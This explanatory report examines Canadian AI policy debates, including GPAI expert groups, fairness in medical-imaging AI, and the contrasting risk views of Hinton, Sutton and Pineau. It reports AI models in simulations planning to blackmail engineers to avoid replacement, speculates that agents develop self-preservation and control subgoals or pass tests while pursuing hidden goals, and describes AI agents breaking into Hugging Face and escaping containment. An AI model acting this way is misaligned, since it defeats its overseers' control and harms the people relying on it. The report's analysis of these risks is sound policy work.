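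Mélanie Bernhardt, Charles Jones and Ben Glocker questioned the study's explanation in a 2022 reply. They argued that errors in the diagnostic labels and differences between the groups in the data could produce similar gaps, which makes it hard to attribute the gaps to the model alone. The objection is fair, but a hospital would still need to know why the model seemed to miss more illness in some patients.

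Later work suggests that the problem is hard to fix permanently. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yuzhe Yang, Ghassemi and colleagues found that the models best at inferring a patient's race, sex or age from an image also tended to have the largest gaps in accuracy between groups. Correcting the models narrowed those gaps on data similar to the training data, but often not on images from other hospitals. This supports Régis's case for monitoring AI after its release, because a model that passes a fairness test in one hospital may fail it in another.

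### The business and innovation nominees

The Innovation and Commercialization group mostly saw risk as something that could stop people from buying or using AI. Jean-François Gagné, who had also advised the European Commission on AI, co-chaired the group, and Foteini Agrafioti worked in its subgroup on new business models. According to GPAI's *Innovation & Commercialization Working Groupe Report* (2020), the group's mandate suggested focusing early on trust, because many people saw trustworthiness as a key challenge in bringing AI research to market.

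The experts listed 13 challenges for private companies. Many were shortages of data, money, computing power and skilled staff. They also noted that people were reluctant to use systems whose decisions they could not understand. They recognised that irresponsible use of AI could cause harm, and recommended ethical principles and clear responsibility for failures. But the consequence they described was that companies without such principles could face crippling fines.

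Agrafioti's subgroup discussed GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that came before ChatGPT. Its members were impressed that it could write poetry and working code, and thought start-ups could build on it. Their main worry about the new business models was that large technology companies might use their data and infrastructure to shut out competitors. The group could not agree on whether this was already happening. According to the report, some members did not agree with everything in it, so Gagné and Agrafioti may not have either.

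The group was also concerned about slow adoption. Most small companies had not adopted AI at all, and many larger ones ran trials that they could not expand.

John Hepburn and Sean Hinton were members of the Future of Work group but did not lead its projects. In 2021, students supervised by the group carried out 30 interviews about uses of AI at work, mostly small trials, as part of a project covering Canada, France, Italy and Spain. GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2021) concluded that most of the trials succeeded but did not continue into regular use.

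The experts attributed this to the way AI disrupts organisations, even when the technology works. At a nuclear power plant, a system for analysing incidents gave technicians too much to think about. A system that detected bacteria in a dairy product made it unclear who would be responsible if contamination got through. A voice assistant saved time, but workers then talked less to their colleagues and spent longer in a noisy room.

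The examples from the interviews are valuable because they reveal problems that an accuracy test would miss. However, thirty interviews cannot show how often workplace AI fails, and the companies were not a representative sample. The group recommended giving workers general AI training, explaining systems in terms of the workers' jobs, and having independent ethics committees review projects.

The same group took a stricter position on working conditions. Its experts noted that ethical guidelines for AI were not binding, which left workers exposed to abuse, and that companies could use voluntary codes to avoid regulation. A separate project aimed to write principles of fair work that employers could apply and others could measure.

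Alexandre Shee joined later. By 2023 the group's projects included fair work, AI training for factory workers, and the effects of generative AI on doctors and on jobs in South America. GPAI's list of members does not show which of these he worked on.

### Present harms and catastrophic risk

A critic who shares Bengio's concerns could say that the business groups were wrong to want companies to adopt AI faster and people to trust it more. Bengio fears that companies are already moving too fast, and that AI could become most dangerous when it works well and people rely on it. For the innovation group, a trustworthy product is one that customers accept and regulators allow. A system could meet that standard by behaving well in tests and still pursue other goals later.

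The reply is that people can measure present harms and act on them now. Ghassemi and her colleagues could count missed diagnoses, try a correction and check whether it worked in another hospital. An employer can ask technicians whether a system makes their job harder. Nobody can yet measure the chance of losing control of AI this way, and even Bengio's safety theorem depends on two numbers that he and his colleagues have not measured.

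This is a good reason for a group of volunteers with a few hours a month to start with present harms, but a weaker reason to leave catastrophic risk to others, because a danger can be serious long before anyone can measure it. Some measures, such as the monitoring after release that Régis supports, would help with both. Monitoring could reveal a biased diagnosis or an AI agent that had begun to evade its controls, if the people doing it looked for both kinds of problem.

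## Where Geoffrey Hinton, Richard Sutton and Joelle Pineau disagree on AI risk

None of these three researchers appears in GPAI's lists of experts from 2020 to 2023, although CEIMIA counted four more Canadian experts than the lists name. They are among the best-known AI researchers based in Canada, and their views have reached the federal government by other routes. Hinton fears that AI will take control away from people, and he wants strict regulation. Sutton also expects AI to gain much of the power, but he thinks people should welcome this. Pineau considers such scenarios a distraction from harms that people can already see and measure.

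### Hinton: AI may take control

Hinton, of the University of Toronto, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. He left Google in 2023 to speak openly about the dangers of AI. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that he had "suddenly switched" his view on whether AI would become more intelligent than people, and that he now thought it was very close to doing so.

Hinton gave his reasons to a Canadian Senate committee on 26 February 2026 (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026). He thinks language models understand what they are saying, though some critics disagree. A model turns each word into thousands of features, so that "cat" activates features such as having whiskers and being a pet. The features of the words in a sentence then affect one another, and the model uses the result to predict the next word. Hinton compared words to flexible Lego blocks that change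 shape until they fit together. He thinks the brain understands a sentence in much the same way, so he regards the models as "alien beings" that understand.

Hinton has often argued that AI could become more intelligent than people because copies of a digital system can share what each has learned, whereas people have to pass on knowledge slowly through language. According to Puresource News, he suggested at a summit in 2026 that models could also get smarter without much new data, by finding and resolving contradictions in what they have already learned. He told the senators that most experts expect AI to surpass people within 20 years.

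Hinton's reason for fearing such an AI is close to Bengio's. At a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, he argued that powerful agents may develop subgoals such as preserving themselves and gaining control, according to the technology company Eastgate Software. A year later, he told American legislators about simulations in which AI models had planned to blackmail engineers to avoid being replaced, as Channel 8's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns* reported. The simulations show that models can come up with such a plan, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

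Hinton has given rough probabilities for different events. In April 2025, he put the chance that AI would take control from people at "very likely more than 1%", according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. In Las Vegas that August, he gave a 10–20% chance that AI would lead to human extinction. These are personal judgements, so the second figure does not show that the danger had grown.

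Hinton's latest warnings are more specific. In an interview with The Guardian in November 2026, he said that AI could cause a large accident within a year, such as a temporary failure of financial systems or power grids. Williams (2026), in *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence*, reported that he expects humanity to learn within a decade whether it can manage the risks. Hinton denied being a catastrophist and thought AI could still lead to a wonderful future, but added that people might have been better off never developing it. He repeated the comparison with Chernobyl later that month in an interview with Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

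In 2016, Hinton predicted that AI would put radiologists out of work. He admitted to the senators that this had not happened, because hospitals used AI to read many more images and still needed radiologists. This is a reason to doubt his predictions about jobs, including the massive unemployment he still expects in other industries, such as call centres. It is a weaker reason to doubt his warnings about loss of control, since that risk depends on the capabilities and goals of AI systems, not on demand for medical scans.

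Hinton wants governments to pay for far more research on how people could live safely with something more intelligent than themselves. He estimated that about 1% of AI researchers, or fewer, work on this. He also wants the law to make companies test chatbots thoroughly before release and publish the results. He argued that if Canada and Europe both insisted on this, American companies might accept the rules everywhere so that they could sell a single product. The plan depends heavily on Europe because Canada is a small market. Hinton also complained that Europe's rules exempt military uses of AI.

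Hinton's best-known proposal is to give AI "maternal instincts". *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes this as a way to counter AI's drive for control. Hinton wants "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because people can fire an assistant but not their mother (TechCentral.ie, 2026). He told the senators that nobody knows whether this is possible. Even if it is, mothers overrule their children, so a caring AI might keep people safe but still make the important decisions for them.

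### Sutton: people should welcome their successors

Sutton, of the University of Alberta, is a leading figure in reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner. He gave a full account of his views in September 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks it inevitable that AI, or people enhanced by AI, will succeed humanity as it is now. His argument has four steps:

1. No government or organisation can speak for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
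2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton's argument does not establish when succession will happen or that it will be good, and he acknowledged that some outcomes would be worse than others. He is optimistic for other reasons. He argued that living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people are starting to design intelligent beings that can design others in turn. He ranks this with the formation of stars, planets and life as one of the great stages of the universe. In his view, people can choose to see AI as their offspring and be proud of it, or see it as alien and be horrified. He also thinks humanity's record is poor enough that people should be open to change.

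Sutton opposes central control of AI's goals, partly because people want different futures and a group that tries to impose its own will come into conflict with others. At a University of Toronto panel, he called it arrogant to assume that human goals are the best ones, and asked who would have the authority to choose them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he also asked whether some AI systems might be more like free individuals than tools or servants. At a conference in Edmonton, he compared attempts to control AI with attempts to control people, such as speech restrictions and tariffs, according to The Logic. In *The future of AI*, he favours "decentralized cooperation" between people and AI systems with different goals. He takes markets as a model because they work well even though buyers and sellers want different things.

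Patel accepted all four steps but did not find them reassuring. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that people would rightly worry about handing power to a generation of them. Change can also make a bad situation worse, as Russians who wanted to be rid of the tsar discovered. Patel suggested treating AI as parents treat children, teaching it to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but not planning its whole life. Sutton doubted that there were universal values to teach, but accepted the idea of general principles and added that change should be voluntary.

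Sutton's condition that the change be voluntary brings him closer to Hinton than his talk of pride suggests. It gives him a reason to oppose an AI that takes control from people who do not want to give it up. The fourth step of his argument also fits badly with his hope for decentralized cooperation. Markets work partly because no participant can take what the others have. If the most intelligent beings gain most of the power, they may not need to cooperate with anyone else.

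The first step can also be doubted. Countries have agreed to limit nuclear weapons without a world government, so the lack of one does not prove that nobody can slow or shape AI. But those limits are incomplete, and code is much easier to copy than a warhead, so Sutton may be right that control would eventually fail. Even then, a delay could give researchers time to make a good outcome more likely.

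### Pineau: start with harms people can measure

Pineau, a McGill University computer scientist, led Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab for nearly eight years. In 2025, she became chief AI officer of Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments. Cohere's slogan is "ROI over AGI", meaning that it puts its customers' return on investment ahead of building human-level AI.

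Pineau told AFP in May 2026 that talk of AGI was a distraction and that some people had "essentially made people scared of AI" without helping them understand the real risks. She listed those risks as job disruption, data privacy and infrastructure security, according to The Star's *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult* (2026). She argued that time spent imagining catastrophes would be better spent on safety problems that companies can work on now, but she did not try to show that a catastrophe was impossible.

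At a summer school on AI safety in June 2026, Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst dismissed scenarios such as machines escaping their servers as unrealistic, according to CIFAR (2026).

Pineau's plan for governments starts with a "taxonomy of risks", a shared list of the ways AI can go wrong. Hemmadi (2026) explained in *Canada’s AI task force is split* that the list would cover visible, measurable risks that cause material harm, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm, defaming someone or violating their intellectual property rights. The government could then issue guidelines on how developers and users should evaluate and report these risks. Pineau would rely on existing laws where possible, with a new federal unit to help each department write rules for its own sector.

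Pineau also argues for publishing models, which lets outsiders study them and customers run them on their own computers. She wants Canada to support open-source technology to "break the monopoly of AI", according to BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*. She argued in TIME's *Joëlle Pineau* (2026) that customers who depend on someone else's cloud service can lose access because of a price rise, a technical failure or a dispute with a government. This happened in June 2026, when the American government forced Anthropic to take two of its models offline. On the podcast AI Inside, Pineau called it a wake-up call.

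Cohere would profit if customers took this advice, because it sells systems they can control themselves. The federal government has also awarded it up to C$240 million for computing power, according to BetaKit's *Cohere exec pledges AI firm will stay Canadian-headquartered amid merger reports*. The June shutdown supports Pineau's point about relying on one supplier, even though she has a commercial interest in making it.

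Pineau does not address one drawback of openness in these statements. A company can withdraw a model from its own cloud service, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. If such a model could help someone make a virus, which is one of Hinton's fears, nobody could shut it off. This matters little for most business software but a great deal for the most capable models.

Events have also weakened the distinction between real and hypothetical risks. In July 2026, two months after Pineau's interview, AI agents broke into the Hugging Face platform. People can now see, count and report cases of AI agents escaping containment, so the risk that Frosst called unrealistic meets Pineau's test for including a risk in her taxonomy. The incidents do not show that AI will take over the world, and Pineau could accept them as a security problem without adopting Hinton's view. But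 a list limited to harms that have already happened would have omitted this risk until July.

### Facts and values

| Question | Hinton | Sutton | Pineau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is loss of control likely? | Likely enough to be an urgent concern | Yes, in the long run, to AI or enhanced people | Gives no estimate and treats it as hypothetical |
| How soon? | AI could surpass people within 20 years | Eventually | Thinks talk of AGI is a distraction |
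| Would it be bad? | Yes, and it could mean extinction | Not necessarily, and people should be proud of AI | Has focused on other harms |
| What should governments do? | Require testing and fund research on control | Avoid central control of AI's goals | Apply existing laws, and have harms measured and reported |

Hinton and Sutton both expect AI to become more intelligent than people, and Sutton is more certain that people as they are now will lose their dominant position. They differ on how AI will get there, since Sutton thinks systems that learn from their own experience will be much more powerful than those trained on human data. Their main disagreement is about values. Hinton wants people to survive and stay in charge, while Sutton looks at the change from "the point of view of the universe" and doesn't think humans have a special right to decide the future. They also disagree about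 whether AI systems with their own goals would cooperate with weaker humans, which evidence could settle, unlike their disagreement about values.

Pineau and Hinton disagree mostly about evidence and priorities. Both worry about jobs and think companies should evaluate their systems. When a senator asked Hinton what legislators should do, he named election corruption and then unemployment as the most urgent problems, ahead of an AI takeover. But Hinton would act on dangers before anyone could measure them, while Pineau wants to start with the measurable ones. More incidents like the one at Hugging Face would strengthen Hinton's case, but Pineau's would grow stronger if several years passed without a serious one.

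Sutton and Pineau both want power over AI to be less concentrated, but for different reasons. Pineau wants customers and countries to control the AI they use, while Sutton questions whether people should control AI's goals at all.

### How these views reached Canadian policy

In September 2025, the federal government appointed 28 advisers to help prepare a new AI strategy. The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy Task Force* lists Pineau as one of four members who worked on safe AI and public trust. Hinton, Sutton and Bengio were not members, but Sam Ramadori of LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, advised on security. Marc-Etienne Ouimette, who had chaired CEIMIA's board, advised on infrastructure.

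The advisers disagreed about regulation. Industry groups mostly wanted it to be light, while academics wanted new laws. Pineau was closer to industry than the other three members of her group. Mary Wells, an engineering dean, wanted "red lines" for AI that was too dangerous to deploy. Doyin Adeyemi, a law and management student, also wanted to ban some uses, and Taylor Owen of McGill proposed a digital safety commission with powers to audit and penalise companies. According to the *Open letter on Canada's AI strategy* (2025), civil society groups outside the task force objected that the consultation was too short and that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, wanted to move away from "over-indexing" on harm prevention.

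Prime Minister Mark Carney launched AI for All, the Government of Canada's AI strategy, on 4 June 2026. The strategy document, *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), promises a "safety-first approach grounded in law", with new legislation on privacy and online safety. It gives the Canadian AI Safety Institute C$50 million to track new risks, do technical research and evaluate AI models. The government also plans a certificate for trustworthy AI products and will work with the leading AI companies to protect Canadians from cyber and national security threats.

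The strategy names Hinton, Bengio and Sutton as the three "godfathers of AI", but its safety chapter is closest to Pineau's position. The chapter concentrates on deepfakes, bias, privacy and online harm to children. It does not mention loss of human control or include the compulsory testing before release that Hinton had requested in the Senate. Sutton's idea that AI systems might be more like free individuals than servants is also absent, and Solomon wrote in his introduction that AI should serve Canadians, "not the other way around".

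The strategy also reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. It treats low trust mainly as an obstacle to adoption, which the government wants to raise from 12% of businesses to 60% by 2034. Pineau had warned the government of a backlash unless it "aggressively" tackled negative public feeling about AI. Hinton told the American legislators that the public was right to be concerned. The strategy's approach resembles Pineau's advice, but she may not have influenced it, because other advisers also stressed trust and officials had more than 11,000 public submissions to draw on.

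Parliament has heard from both sides, with Hinton speaking to the Senate in February 2026 and Pineau testifying to the House of Commons industry committee in April. The House committee finished its hearings on 16 June and planned to report in the autumn, according to Giuliani (2026). Bengio chairs the working group on responsible and safe AI within the government's Advisory Council on AI, whose members include a Cohere executive and a former student of Sutton's, according to the Government of Canada's *Member biographies*. In September, Canada joined Germany in promising money to LawZero, so the government is now funding research on loss of control, although its strategy's safety chapter does not mention the problem.
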